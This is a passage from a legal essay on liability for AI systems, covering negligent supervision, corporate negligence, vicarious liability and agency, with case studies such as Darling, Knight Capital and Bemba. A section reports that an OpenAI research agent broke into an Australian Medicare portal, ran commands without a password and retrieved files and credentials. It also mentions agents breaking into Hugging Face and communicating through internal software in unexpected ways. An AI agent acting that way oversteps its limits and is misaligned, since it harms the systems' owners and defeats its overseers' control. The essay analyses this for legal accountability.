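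Negligent entrustment means giving something dangerous to a person who is unfit to use it. In *Dixon v Bell* (1816), a man sent a servant girl of about thirteen to collect his loaded gun. He had asked the person keeping it to remove the priming and assumed this made it safe. The girl playfully aimed it at a child and pulled the trigger, and the child lost an eye. The court held the owner liable because he should have made the gun harmless before letting her carry it. Modern American claims often involve someone who lends a car to a drunk or unlicensed driver. The claimant must generally prove that the lender knew, or had reason to know, that the driver was unfit.

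This rule applies fairly well to a hospital that lets an untrained temporary worker run its dosing software. It applies less well when the unfit user is an AI system, such as an agent that a company gives the login to its bank account, because the cases all concern people.

### Can a firm negligently supervise software?

A claim for "negligent supervision of an AI agent" may face a technical problem in an American court because Section 7.05 concerns legal agents, and software is not one. Many courts also require proof that the badly supervised employee committed a wrong, which software cannot do in the legal sense. The Supreme Court of Iowa applied this requirement in *Schoff v. Combined Insurance* (1999).

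The claimant can avoid the problem by pleading ordinary negligence. Section 213 of the older *Restatement (Second) of Agency* (1958) even treated carelessness with people and with tools together. It covered an employer who was negligent in using "improper persons or instrumentalities" for risky work, or in supervising the activity. A hospital that buys unsuitable dosing software has chosen an improper instrumentality, so the family doesn't have to argue that the software is an employee.

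Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, thinks that AI agents largely resemble traditional products, though he accepts that neither developers nor deployers fully determine in advance what these systems do. In his view, tort law needs specific adjustments rather than a new framework. Agents may be unlike other tools in choosing their own steps, but courts have long experience with negligence claims about things that act by themselves. In *Draper v Hodder* (1972), a pack of Jack Russell terriers attacked a small child. Their breeder had no particular reason to think any one of them was vicious, but the Court of Appeal held him liable in negligence because he should have known that terriers can be dangerous when they roam in a pack.

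Ordinary negligence is therefore the better description, but the list of supervisory duties is still a useful guide to what a careful firm does:

| Duty towards an employee | Nearest equivalent for software | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Selecting | Testing a system on the intended task | A firm can test software on thousands of past cases |
| Training | Configuring the system and training its users | A deployer often can't retrain the system itself |
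| Instructing | Written instructions, permissions and spending limits | A technical limit works even if the system ignores its instructions |
| Watching | Logs, alerts and sample checks | The system may act too fast for anyone to follow |
| Retaining | Continuing to use a system after errors | The same fault may exist in every copy |

The last row affects what a claimant must prove about knowledge. An employer who learns that one nurse is careless learns little about the other nurses, but a developer that learns of a decimal-point error at one hospital has good reason to suspect the same error at every hospital running that version. The deployer may not know about the error unless the developer tells it.

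Negligent supervision still applies directly to the people who oversee AI, although the *Schoff* rule can produce an odd result. Suppose the hospital gave one pharmacist thirty pumps to watch, and she missed the overdose despite doing everything a careful pharmacist could. She committed no wrong, so a claim that the hospital negligently supervised her could fail in a state with that rule. The claim would be easier if she had also been careless, even though the hospital is more clearly to blame when she was careful. An ordinary negligence claim avoids this problem because the family can argue that the hospital should not have arranged the monitoring that way.

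Htin, in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, would make that argument easier to win. He proposes that a deployer should count as negligent if it puts a human in the loop without designing the role around human limits. Operators would also need practice with the system's failures as well as its normal operation. Htin measures carelessness with a formula that the American judge Learned Hand set out in 1947. A party is negligent if the burden of a precaution, *B*, is less than the probability of harm, *P*, multiplied by the size of the loss, *L*:

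*B* < *P* × *L*

The size of *B* depends heavily on whose precaution the court considers. Htin points out that *B* may be enormous if a hospital asks a doctor to verify a pattern that no human eye can see. But *B* can be quite small for the hospital, which might be able to test the tool on old scans whose correct diagnosis it already knows.

### *Darling* and the hospital that said it could not intervene

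In *Darling v. Charleston Community Memorial Hospital* (1965), the Supreme Court of Illinois considered what a hospital must do to supervise treatment that it is not allowed to carry out itself. Dorrence Darling, 18, broke his leg in a college football game in November 1960. Dr. John Alexander, who was on emergency call, put it in a plaster cast. Soon afterwards Darling was in great pain, and his toes became swollen and dark, then cold and numb. Alexander notched the cast the next day and cut it further the day after. When he finally split it with a saw, he cut the leg on both sides. One witness said the stench in the room was the worst he had smelled since the Second World War. Darling stayed another eleven days before moving to a larger hospital in St. Louis, where surgeons tried to save the leg but eventually had to amputate it below the knee.

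Alexander settled for $40,000. The hospital went to trial and argued that only a licensed individual can practise medicine, so it was "powerless under the law to forbid or command any act" by a doctor. It claimed that it had to choose its doctors carefully but could then leave the treatment to them. The jury awarded Darling $150,000, and the courts subtracted Alexander's settlement, so the hospital had to pay $110,000.

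The Supreme Court upheld the award on either of two grounds. The jury could find that the hospital had too few trained nurses at the bedside who could recognise and report gangrene. It could also find that the hospital should have reviewed Alexander's work or required him to consult a specialist. If the nurses had recognised the danger, they would have had a duty to tell Alexander and, if he did nothing, the hospital authorities.

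The hospital's argument about authority was partly right. An administrator could not treat the leg or dictate how Alexander should treat it, but she could have sent for someone who knew how. She also had enough time, since the symptoms developed over days. But the hospital had no reliable way to get the information to people who would act on it, and only the hospital could create one.

A hospital that uses AI could similarly argue that nobody on its staff can see inside the dosing software or correct its calculations. Under the reasoning in *Darling*, that would not excuse a hospital that had no one able to recognise a suspicious dose, or no procedure for reporting one. The analogy is weaker for harm that gives no warning. Darling's nurses could see and smell that something was wrong, whereas a single wrong dose can harm a patient before any symptoms appear.

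The hospital also argued that it had done what similar hospitals usually did. The court treated custom as relevant but not conclusive, because a whole profession may be slow to adopt a sensible precaution. It took the same view of state regulations, accreditation standards and the hospital's own bylaws. This ruling counts against Htin's suggestion that following any widely recognised standard for AI risk should be good initial evidence of reasonable care. Such a rule would give companies more certainty, but a company could follow a general standard closely and still miss an obvious weakness in its own system.

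Other states have since developed *Darling* into a doctrine of "corporate negligence". In *Thompson v. Nason Hospital* (1991), the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania held that a hospital must oversee the patient care provided by everyone who practises medicine on its premises, and must adopt and enforce adequate rules. The claimant must also prove that the hospital knew, or should have known, of the problem.

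### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

The trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million on 1 August 2012 because of software its staff could not stop in time. The software was not AI, but it placed orders by itself while people monitored it. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the US securities regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), describes the events. Knight agreed to the order without admitting or denying most of its findings.

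Knight's order router split large "parent" orders from customers into smaller "child" orders and sent these to the exchanges. It still contained an old feature called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg originally counted the shares bought or sold and stopped when the parent order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved that counter elsewhere and did not retest Power Peg, which would no longer stop when a parent order was complete.

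In July 2012 Knight prepared the router for a new trading programme at the New York Stock Exchange. The new code reused a setting that had once switched on Power Peg. A technician copying the code to the router's eight servers missed one. Nobody checked his work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check.

At about 8.01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system began sending emails that mentioned the router and an error described as "Power Peg disabled". Knight staff received 97 of them before the market opened at 9.30. The emails were not designed as alerts, staff generally didn't read messages of that type, and nobody acted on them.

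When trading began, the eighth server received 212 parent orders and kept sending child orders for them long after they were complete. In about 45 minutes, Knight made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. It ended up with unwanted positions of about $3.5 billion in shares it had bought and $3.15 billion in shares it had sold without owning them.

Senior staff saw large positions building up as soon as the market opened, but they had much more difficulty working out what was wrong. The positions appeared in an account that mixed trades from several sources. The monitoring screen did not display the account's $2 million limit, and it lagged when trading was heavy. Knight had no clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market, so its technicians tried to repair the router while it was still trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers that had been working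 correctly, which activated Power Peg on those servers too.

### Why the useful controls had to exist already

The SEC identified several controls that Knight lacked. Each could have prevented or limited the loss, but only if someone had set it up before the market opened:

| Control | When Knight needed it | What it could have done |
|---|---|---|
| Retest the old code after moving the counter | 2005 | Reveal that Power Peg no longer knew when to stop |
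| Have a second technician check the installation | July 2012 | Find the eighth server |
| Make someone responsible for the error emails | Before 8.01 a.m. | Give staff almost 90 minutes to find the fault |
| Compare orders leaving the router with those entering it | Before 9.30 a.m. | Detect the flood of duplicate orders |
| Link a firm-wide limit to the router | Before 9.30 a.m. | Stop new orders automatically |
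| Write a rule on when to disconnect | Before 9.30 a.m. | Let staff stop trading before they knew the cause |

The final control still depends on a person acting during the emergency. If the losses had built up evenly, disconnecting after five minutes would have reduced them to about $51 million. But staff are much more likely to take such a drastic step that quickly if they already have permission.

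Some of these precautions were cheap by Hand's formula. If a second technician's check had cost $500, it would have been worth doing even if it reduced the chance of a $460 million loss by only one in 920,000. Most of the loss fell on Knight itself, whereas a negligence court would count the risk to other people. But the same reasoning would apply if the money had belonged to customers.

Knight's chief executive had the authority to order every control in the table. In March 2012 he signed a certificate about the firm's market controls, after eight senior employees signed similar statements for him. The rule required him to certify that the controls complied with it, but the certificate stated only that Knight had "processes" to comply. The SEC accepted that this was a drafting error and that he had believed the controls were adequate. The reviews behind the certificate did not cover the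 possibility that the router might malfunction.

He might have found out by asking about an earlier accident. In October 2011, another Knight trading desk had accidentally used test data in live trading and lost nearly $7.5 million. The firm fixed that fault but did not consider whether its systems could send erroneous orders for other reasons. After that loss, Knight would have found it hard to argue that nobody could have foreseen expensive trading errors.

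The SEC fined Knight $12 million, about 2.6% of the loss, and required it to hire an independent consultant. The SEC (2013) described the case as its first enforcement action under its market access rule, which requires brokers to control the risks of trading directly on exchanges. The order did not charge the chief executive or the technician.

Knight had broken a specific rule, so the SEC did not have to prove negligence or identify a victim. Other investors traded at worse prices because of the errors, but they would have struggled to sue for negligence because their losses were purely financial. The order is therefore better evidence of what careful supervision requires than of who can recover compensation.

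### What the law expects of a military commander

Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, makes a military commander criminally responsible for crimes by forces under his effective control if he failed to control them properly. He is responsible only if he knew about the crimes, or should have known in the circumstances, and failed to take "all necessary and reasonable measures within his power" to prevent or repress them or to report them for investigation. The knowledge requirement is stricter for civilian leaders, who must have known about the crimes or consciously disregarded information that clearly indicated them.

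The court's leading decision on these measures concerns Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese politician who led an armed movement. In October 2002 he sent about 1,500 troops into the neighbouring Central African Republic to help its president fight a rebellion. The troops murdered, raped and robbed civilians over several months, while Bemba spent most of that time in Congo. He visited the troops, warned them about misconduct and set up inquiries, and a military court tried seven soldiers for minor looting. The trial judges thought these steps were inadequate and not genuine. In 2016 they convicted Bemba and sentenced him to 18 years in prison.

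In June 2018 the Appeals Chamber acquitted him by three votes to two. The majority held that many of the crimes he was convicted of fell outside the charges. It also found serious errors in how the trial judges had assessed his efforts to control the troops. The judges had given too little attention to the difficulties that a "remote commander" faces in investigating crimes in a foreign country, where he depends on its government's cooperation. They had also relied too heavily on his wish to protect his movement's reputation, although a measure can work whatever its motive. In the majority's view, a commander doesn't have to take every conceivable measure, and judges must identify what he should have done in practice instead of listing theoretical options with hindsight.

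### The criticism of *Bemba*, and how far the comparison goes

The two dissenting judges would have upheld the conviction. They thought the trial judges had considered Bemba's difficulties and had good grounds for finding that he could have done much more. They also criticised the majority for giving too little weight to the findings of judges who had heard the evidence over several years. The law professor Diane Marie Amann called her critique *In Bemba and Beyond, Crimes Adjudged to Commit Themselves*. Other critics objected that Article 28 does not distinguish between nearby and remote commanders, and worried that leaders could protect themselves by staying away from the fighting.

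The majority did not exempt remote commanders, and it was right to require a realistic account of what the accused could have done. Distance is still a serious concern, because a leader can choose to be remote. If he sends troops abroad with no reliable way to learn about their crimes, a court should also examine that decision. The same applies to a company that starts an automated system without logs or alerts and later pleads that nobody knew what the system was doing.

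There are good reasons not to apply Article 28 directly to AI. The article requires that someone under the commander committed an international crime, which software can't do. The standard of proof is also much higher than in a negligence claim. A convicted commander may spend years in prison for crimes that others carried out, whereas a negligent company usually pays money. An acquittal like Bemba's is therefore weak evidence of whether a similarly remote company director took reasonable care.

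Bemba also faced difficulties that most companies do not. He needed another government's help to investigate, and the people he commanded could lie to him or disobey. A company that runs its own AI agent can usually restrict the agent's access, record what it does and switch it off without anyone's permission. If the company has set up those controls, its distance from the computer matters very little.

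### An OpenAI agent and the Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI had asked it to research spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in the state of Victoria. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another health agency's site. It then got the Medicare server to run commands without a password.

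The agent retrieved internal files and statistics and wrote files to the server, but investigators have found no evidence that it saw patients' records. In its first email to the Australian government, OpenAI said its review had found no evidence of access to credentials. But its later statement, quoted in *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026), listed credentials among the things the agent had retrieved.

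OpenAI developed and deployed the agent, so it had full authority over the test. It had chosen the task and was running an experimental model without all the safeguards of its public products. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised and acknowledged that its models had accessed government websites in unauthorised ways. The lack of authorisation would not defeat a claim about poor control, since the complaint would be that OpenAI failed to keep the agent within its limits. Similarly, in *Detecting AI Agent Failures Is Not Enough to Govern Them*, Singh (2026) discusses OpenAI agents that broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July, and argues that describing agents as "going rogue" hides OpenAI's responsibility for the conditions that made the breach possible.

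No published account identifies an employee who was watching the Medicare test and could have stopped it. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) quotes an unnamed OpenAI employee who said that the company did not monitor models under evaluation by default. If that was true of this test, OpenAI had not assigned anyone to monitor it, so there was no careless monitor to blame and nobody had a real chance of noticing the break-in as it happened. OpenAI found the break-in only in August, when the Hugging Face breach led it to review earlier activity.

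OpenAI could have acted before the test began. Gibson reports that it has since restricted network access, expanded its monitoring and introduced controls to block live internet access, so it had the technical means to limit an agent. In its technical report on the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI states that the safeguards on its public products would have detected that breach as unsafe. They might well have detected the Medicare break-in too, but the report covers a different incident. Blocking the internet would have interfered with the training, which was meant to make the model better at finding public information. A filter that let the agent read public pages but not send commands to servers might have been a reasonable compromise.

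What OpenAI knew in June is less certain. The Hugging Face breach had not happened yet, so it can't count as a warning. But the technical report describes agents that, in May, used internal software in unexpected ways to communicate with one another. *When AI Agents Break In, Governments Shouldn't Be Stuck With the Cleanup* (Stone, 2026) cites a *New York Times* report that, months before the July breach, employees had complained about poor monitoring of tests and the company had ignored them. Documents confirming that senior staff received those complaints before the Medicare test would make it much easier to prove that OpenAI should have foreseen this kind of harm.

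Services Australia, which runs the portal, also had some power to prevent the break-in, because it could have fixed the flaw in its server. Nothing published so far shows that it knew about the flaw before September, and it had no say in whether OpenAI ran the test. Even if it could prove negligence, its main loss appears to be the cost of investigating, which a court might treat as purely financial. Officials could not tell Stone how much the investigation had cost when he asked.

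The case about OpenAI's conduct after the discovery has firmer evidence. OpenAI found the break-in on 11 August, 54 days after it happened, and took another 30 days to tell the Australian government. It then emailed an inbox meant for tips from the public, where staff saw the message almost 36 hours later in a daily check. During that month OpenAI knew about a serious flaw in a government server, and the agency apparently did not. If a criminal had used the flaw in early September, OpenAI could have argued that it hadn't created the flaw, but it couldn't have denied knowing about it.

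## Vicarious liability and the question of who was in control

A hospital that bought good software and trained its staff well may still have to compensate the baby's family if its pharmacist was careless, because vicarious liability doesn't depend on any fault by the employer. The clinical director isn't vicariously liable for the pharmacist, even though she was in command of the system, because the hospital employs them both and only an employer is liable in this way. English judges applied this rule to managers as early as *Stone v Cartwright* (1795).

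Identifying the employer is harder when one firm employs an overseer and another gives her instructions. Suppose the developer of the dosing software also supplies a pharmacist to watch the pumps, and she works on the hospital's wards under the hospital's rules. The contract might call her the hospital's employee while she works there. If she carelessly ignores an alarm, the baby's family will want to know whether that clause binds them.

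### The crane driver and the fitter's mate

The House of Lords dealt with a similar clause in *Mersey Docks and Harbour Board v Coggins and Griffith (Liverpool) Ltd* (1947). The Board hired out a mobile crane and its driver to a firm of stevedores. The driver worked the crane carelessly and injured a man who was checking cargo. The hire contract made the driver the stevedores' servant, but the Board still paid him and could dismiss him. The stevedores could tell him which load to lift and where to put it, but not how to work the controls, and he said in evidence that he took no orders from anybody.

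The Lords held the Board liable because the usual employer has to prove that responsibility has passed to the hirer, and the Board had not done so. Brightmine's *Mersey Docks and Harbour Board Ltd v Coggins and Griffith (Liverpool) Ltd*, a summary for employers, adds that the contract between the two firms could not affect liability to the injured man. It also notes that the stevedores would have counted as the driver's employer if the fault had been in how they used the crane. By the same reasoning, the developer would probably be liable for the pharmacist it supplied, whatever the contract called her, unless the hospital had told her how to respond to alarms. The two companies could still agree which of them would ultimately bear the cost.

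Judges long assumed that only one employer could be vicariously liable for a single careless act. The Court of Appeal abandoned that assumption in *Viasystems v Thermal Transfer* (2005), a case about a flooded factory. CMS Law-Now's *Recent Health and Safety cases round-up* (2006) explains that the company installing the factory's air conditioning had subcontracted the ducting to a second firm, which obtained fitters and fitters' mates from a third on a labour-only basis. One of the mates, Mr Strang, crawled through a duct and damaged the sprinkler system. Two fitters had been supervising him, one from the third firm and one working for the second.

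According to XpertHR's *Employer's liability*, the court focused on the negligent act and then asked who was responsible for preventing it. It decided that both firms were, and Mondaq's *Vicarious liability* reports that each had to pay half. An equal split was the natural result because neither firm was itself at fault, so the court had no degrees of blame to compare.

The court's approach depends mainly on authority, although it resembles a test of the power to prevent harm. XpertHR calls the accident "momentary foolishness", and the two fitters may have had no time to stop it. Their firms were liable because they were entitled to control Strang, whether or not anyone could have done so in those few seconds. The commentary to the *Restatement (Third) of Agency* gives more weight to prevention. When one employer lends a worker to another, it recommends placing liability on whichever employer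 was better placed to take measures to prevent the injury.

### Surgeons as captains of the ship

American courts once turned a comparison between a surgeon and a ship's captain into a rule of liability, and then had to undo it. The comparison comes from *McConnell v. Williams* (1949), a Pennsylvania case about a caesarean birth. The surgeon had asked the hospital for a particular intern to assist him and look after the baby. When the mother bled heavily and needed his full attention, he handed the newborn to the intern. The intern squirted far too much silver nitrate, a caustic solution that prevents infection, into the baby's eyes and didn't rinse it out promptly. The child lost her right eye, and the left was permanently scarred.

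The parents accepted that the surgeon himself had not been careless. The trial judge threw out their claim, but the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania sent it to a jury. Justice Stern compared a surgeon in the operating room to the captain of a ship, in charge of everyone on board. The jury could treat the intern as the surgeon's temporary employee if the surgeon had the right to give orders about the act that the intern performed carelessly, even if he had not used that right. The surgeon had more or less conceded that he had this right by testifying that everyone in the room was subject to his orders. He still had little power to prevent the injury, since he was trying to stop a haemorrhage while the intern treated the baby's eyes.

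The rule had a practical reason. Many hospitals were charities, and patients could not sue them. AANA's *Surgeons' liability for negligence of CRNAs* (1989), a legal briefing for nurse anaesthetists, quotes a West Virginia court's view that Pennsylvania adopted the doctrine to get around this immunity. If the patient couldn't sue the surgeon either, she might have had nobody to sue except an intern. Courts soon applied the doctrine to surgeons who were not present. Justice Jones, dissenting in the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania's *Yorston v. Pennell* (1959), objected that the majority was holding a surgeon liable for the conduct of two junior doctors whom he neither employed nor could dismiss, and who had acted outside his presence.

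The Supreme Court of Texas rejected the "captain of the ship" doctrine in *Sparger v. Worley Hospital, Inc* (1977), a case about a surgical team that left a sponge inside a patient. A jury found that the nurses had miscounted the sponges, but did not find that the surgeon, Dr. Sparger, had been careless or that the nurses had become his employees for the purpose of counting. An appeal court held him liable anyway as captain of the ship. Justice Pope, writing for the Supreme Court majority, called the doctrine "a false special rule of agency" and said courts should instead use the ordinary test of who had the right to control the details of the specific act. He added that even a real captain is not personally liable for the misconduct of individual sailors.

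The evidence about control was mixed. The hospital had hired the nurses, assigned them to the operation and written the manual that specified when to count sponges. If a sponge was still missing after a search, the manual required an X-ray that the surgeon could not refuse. But Sparger had asked for another count before closing the skin, and one nurse testified that she was supposed to follow a surgeon's orders without question. Apparently he could order extra checks but could not cancel those the manual required. Justice Johnson, who dissented, thought this evidence overwhelmingly proved that Sparger had the right to control the count. If a surgeon lacked that right, Johnson would have held him negligent for not insisting on it.

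The dissent has a point about incentives, because a surgeon who expects to pay for a miscount will take more interest in the counting. But the hospital had the same incentive and could improve the counting for every surgeon who worked there. The Supreme Court sent the case back to the appeal court to review the weight of the evidence. In *Worley Hospital, Inc. v. Caldwell*, Robinson (1977) then upheld the jury's finding, so only the hospital had to pay.

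Pope also quoted Justice Frankfurter's warning that a legal phrase's "felicity leads to its lazy repetition" until courts treat it as a formula. "Human in command" could become such a formula. A clinical director who chooses a dosing system has authority over the wards and dose limits, but a court would have to determine separately whether she had authority over how a pharmacist from another company answers an alarm.

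### How far control still matters

Control now matters less in English law. In *Various Claimants v Catholic Child Welfare Society* (2012), the Supreme Court observed that an employer can usually direct what a skilled employee does but not how she does it. A hospital manager can't tell a pharmacist how to use her professional judgement, yet the pharmacist is plainly the hospital's employee. When deciding whether two organisations shared liability, the court considered whether the worker was part of both organisations' business. It preferred this to the earlier approach, which depended on who could have stopped Mr Strang.

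*Barclays Bank v Various Claimants* (2020) set a firmer limit. The bank had sent job applicants and employees to a doctor for medical examinations, using its own forms, and 126 people alleged that he had sexually assaulted them. The Supreme Court held that the bank was not vicariously liable because the doctor was in business on his own account. He had other patients and clients, carried his own insurance, could refuse an examination and earned a fee for each report. Judges need to weigh control and similar factors only when it is unclear whether a relationship resembles employment.

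In *Trustees of the Barry Congregation of Jehovah's Witnesses v BXB* (2023), an elder had raped a member of his congregation at his home. The Supreme Court listed several features that can make a relationship akin to employment, including control, payment and how central the work is to the organisation. It found that the elder's role was akin to employment, which met the first requirement for vicarious liability. The claim failed because the rape was not closely enough connected with what the congregation had authorised him to do as an elder.

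An overseer who misses an error while doing her job will rarely raise that last problem. *Barclays* matters more for AI, because an organisation could hire freelancers to check its system's output. Suppose a freelance radiologist reviews AI-read scans for eight hospitals, sets her own hours and insures herself. A hospital might decide how much of each scan she sees and still not be vicariously liable for her negligence. If she works full time for one hospital and can't refuse its shifts, a court may well treat her as if she were an employee. American courts give control more weight, because the *Restatement (Third) of Agency* defines an employee as someone whose principal has the right to control the manner and means of the work.

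### Why nobody is vicariously liable for software

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce concludes that nobody can be vicariously liable for what the dosing software does, although the software may look like an employee because it does part of a pharmacist's work and follows the hospital's instructions. *You could be liable for not using AI* (Mandagere, 2026) explains that vicarious liability requires another legal person to have committed a tort, meaning a civil wrong such as negligence, and software is not a legal person.

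An employee who uses the software can commit a tort, so the hospital is still liable if its pharmacist carelessly accepts an absurd dose. In *McConnell*, Stern similarly thought that lending a surgeon an intern was obviously different from supplying "mere mechanical implements or medicines", because the intern became subject to the surgeon's orders. Dosing software also carries out instructions, but for vicarious liability it counts as an implement, like a syringe.

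The hospital must therefore compensate the baby's family if the pharmacist carelessly miscalculates the dose, but vicarious liability doesn't require it to pay if the software makes the same mistake and a careful pharmacist couldn't have caught it.

### The hospital's non-delegable duty

For patients, the Taskforce relies mainly on the non-delegable duty. In its example, an NHS Trust, the public body that runs a hospital, buys a diagnostic tool from an outside developer, and a defect in the tool harms a patient. The Trust cannot escape liability by blaming the developer, because diagnosis is an integral part of the healthcare the Trust has taken responsibility for providing.

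A&O Shearman reads the example as covering a Trust that took every reasonable step to keep patients safe. The Trust would pay the patient, who would not have to work out whether the fault lay in the model, the settings or the way the hospital connected the model to its records. The Trust could then seek a contribution from the developer under the Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978. Clyde & Co recommends that hospitals also obtain indemnities when they buy such tools, since a contract can make it simpler to recover the money.

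The example is harder to reconcile with older cases. In *Woodland*, the swimming lesson case, the contractor had been negligent in performing the task that the education authority had delegated. A developer that carelessly trains a diagnostic tool has also been negligent, but the hospital could argue that it bought the tool and did the diagnosing itself. It would cite *Davie v New Merton Board Mills* (1959), in which a badly made tool injured a worker's eye. The House of Lords held that his employer was not liable for the manufacturer's carelessness because it had bought the tool from a reputable supplier. Parliament reversed that result for employees in 1969 but passed no equivalent rule for patients.

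The Taskforce has the better argument when the software itself does the diagnosing. Unlike a hammer, which does none of a carpenter's job without him, a system that clears scans before any radiologist sees them has taken over something the hospital promised to do carefully. The argument is weaker for a tool that only offers a radiologist a second opinion. So a patient may have a stronger claim under this duty when the hospital uses fewer humans.

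Even then, a court would have to decide what happens if the developer was also careful. The Taskforce's example refers to a defect, not to negligence, and software can have a defect that no reasonable developer would have found. If the court requires negligence, the family must still investigate the developer. If a defect is enough, the hospital is close to guaranteeing that its software works. Few other organisations would face such a duty, since courts recognise it only in relationships such as hospital and patient, school and pupil, or employer and employee.

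### Proposals to treat AI like an employee

Some American scholars would extend employer liability to AI. In *Holding AI Accountable*, Lior (2024) points out that an AI system has no money to compensate anyone, whereas the organisation behind it can pay or buy insurance. Making that organisation liable would also give it a reason to choose and monitor the system carefully.

Lior would place liability on those best able to affect the system's actions through monitoring, supervision and guidance. She expects this often to mean the developer at first, and the operator or owner as use spreads. If several parties share control, each would be liable for the whole loss. Looking at who can influence the system is more useful than checking who had a particular job title. But a court that applied the test literally could place liability on the pharmacist watching thirty pumps, who may monitor the system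 more closely than anyone else. The test makes more sense if it applies only to organisations, which decide how many pharmacists to employ.

Employers are not usually liable when an employee goes off on what judges call a "frolic of his own". Lior thinks this exception is irrelevant to AI agents because they exist only to carry out the functions people give them. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, imagines an agent that a user sends to buy party supplies, but which starts an unrelated exchange with a stranger online and defrauds him. It would be hard to call the fraud part of its job. Developers have reported enough unexpected behaviour by agents that the example is not far-fetched. Many cases would be easier to decide, though. For example, the OpenAI agent that broke into the Medicare portal was still looking for the information OpenAI had asked it to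 find.

A more basic difficulty is defining "negligence" by a machine. Either the law must give AI agents duties they can breach, an option that the Institute for Law & AI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* discusses, or courts must decide whether a person who did what the system did would have been negligent.

Ramakrishnan tests the second option with the case of a user who asks a chatbot whether a type of mushroom is edible, is told yes, and is poisoned. If the chatbot made up the answer, a court might compare it with a professional who invents facts for a client. If it took the answer from a database that the developer supplied, the court would have to decide whether the chatbot should have trusted its developer. If that trust was reasonable, the chatbot wasn't "negligent", even though the developer may have been careless in supplying a bad database. Ramakrishnan finds it absurd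 for the developer's liability to depend on where the wrong answer came from.

He gives another example in which a user tells one of a developer's models something that shows she is probably suicidal. A week later she asks a different model from the same company for the heights of nearby buildings, and it gives them to her. The second model had no access to the earlier conversation, so its answer might count as reasonable. The company could therefore reduce its vicarious liability by keeping its models from sharing information. As Ramakrishnan points out, a claimant could still sue the company directly for its own negligence in deciding to keep them separate, which is the decision that mattered.

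Courts would also have to choose what to compare the machine with. Suppose a system examines 1,000 scans that contain tumours and misses 30 of them. Careful radiologists would have missed 80, but any of them would have spotted 12 of the 30 that the system missed. A newer system would have found 25 of the 30. The number of "negligent" mistakes depends on the comparison:

| Comparison | Negligent mistakes |
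|---|---|
| Each answer with what a careful radiologist would have said | 12 |
| Overall accuracy with that of careful radiologists | 0 |
| Each answer with what the newer system would have said | 25 |

The comparison in the top row is the closest to existing law, because a doctor's excellent record is no defence to a careless mistake. Under it, a hospital would have to pay for some errors by a system that was safer overall than its staff. Comparing overall accuracy would leave all 30 patients without a claim. Comparing the system with a newer one would make a purchase that was reasonable at the time negligent as soon as something better came out, unless courts gave hospitals time to upgrade.

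Ramakrishnan prefers to keep the claim focused on human negligence but make it easier to prove. If a model does something very like a crime or an intentional wrong, or clearly performs less safely than people can legitimately expect, he would let the claimant go to a jury without further evidence that the developer was careless. This is a good answer to the problem of proof, because developers have most of the evidence about how they built their systems. It also avoids having to decide what a chatbot should have believed. But the victim would still get nothing if the jury found that the developer took reasonable care.

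### Removing the overseer

Vicarious liability can give an organisation a financial reason to remove its overseers. In a hypothetical group of hospitals, pharmacists approve every AI-calculated dose, but 40 overdoses still get through each year. In 25 cases the pharmacist was careless, so the hospitals pay. In the other 15, a careful pharmacist would also have missed the error. The hospitals then install better software that needs no approval, and overdoses fall to 30 a year. Nobody was careless in choosing, testing or running the software, so the hospitals are not vicariously liable for any of the 30.

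With the pharmacists removed, ten fewer patients suffer an overdose, but the number who have no negligence claim against anyone doubles from 15 to 30. According to Slaughter and May, when harm occurs without fault, the loss usually stays with the person who suffered it unless a contract provides otherwise. A court could not sensibly call removing the pharmacists negligent, since it made patients safer. The gap in compensation is therefore most likely to appear when removing the human was a reasonable decision.

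If the software had let through 60 overdoses, a family could argue that the hospitals were careless to remove the pharmacists. The hardest case is software that is only slightly worse, with perhaps 42 overdoses. The hospitals would save the pharmacists' salaries and the cost of 25 negligence claims, but two more patients a year would suffer an overdose. Under Hand's formula, a court might accept the change if keeping the pharmacists cost more than those two injuries.

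The developer may become the more natural defendant. Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* reports the Taskforce's view that a developer is more likely to be liable for a system's autonomous actions the more the system can do without human input. The Taskforce also compares autonomous AI to a child, whose limited independence does not usually excuse an adult who should have prevented the harm. A developer therefore can't avoid liability just by arguing that the system made its own decision. The claimant must still show carelessness, and Mandagere notes that a negligence claim may fail if a reasonable programmer would have found the failure difficult to predict.

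Hospital patients could still rely on the non-delegable duty if courts accept the Taskforce's example. Someone like the cargo checker in *Mersey Docks* would have fewer options. The Board had to pay him because its driver was careless. If software drove the crane and made the same mistake, he would have to prove that a person was careless or sue the crane's producer for a defective product. The product claim may succeed because a crane is a physical object with software inside it. It might fail if the faulty instruction came from a separate online service that planned the lifts. If he also could not prove that anyone was careless, he would bear the loss himself.

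## Agency law and acts treated as the organisation's own

An organisation may be legally responsible for statements and agreements made through its software, even though it isn't vicariously liable for the software's mistakes. If an airline's chatbot promises a refund, a court can treat the promise as the airline's own, and the customer doesn't have to identify an employee who did something wrong. The rules for attributing such promises to the organisation come partly from agency law.

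### Authority and ratification

Actual authority depends on what the agent reasonably believes the principal wants, so it can be implied. An office manager whose employer tells her to keep the office running has authority to order paper, even if the employer never mentioned it.

Apparent authority depends on what an outsider reasonably believes because of something the principal did, so a person can't create it just by claiming to have authority. In *Freeman & Lockyer v Buckhurst Park Properties* (1964), a property company's board let one director act as managing director without ever appointing him. He hired a firm of architects, and the company refused to pay them. The Court of Appeal held that the contract bound the company because the board had let him appear to have a managing director's usual powers.

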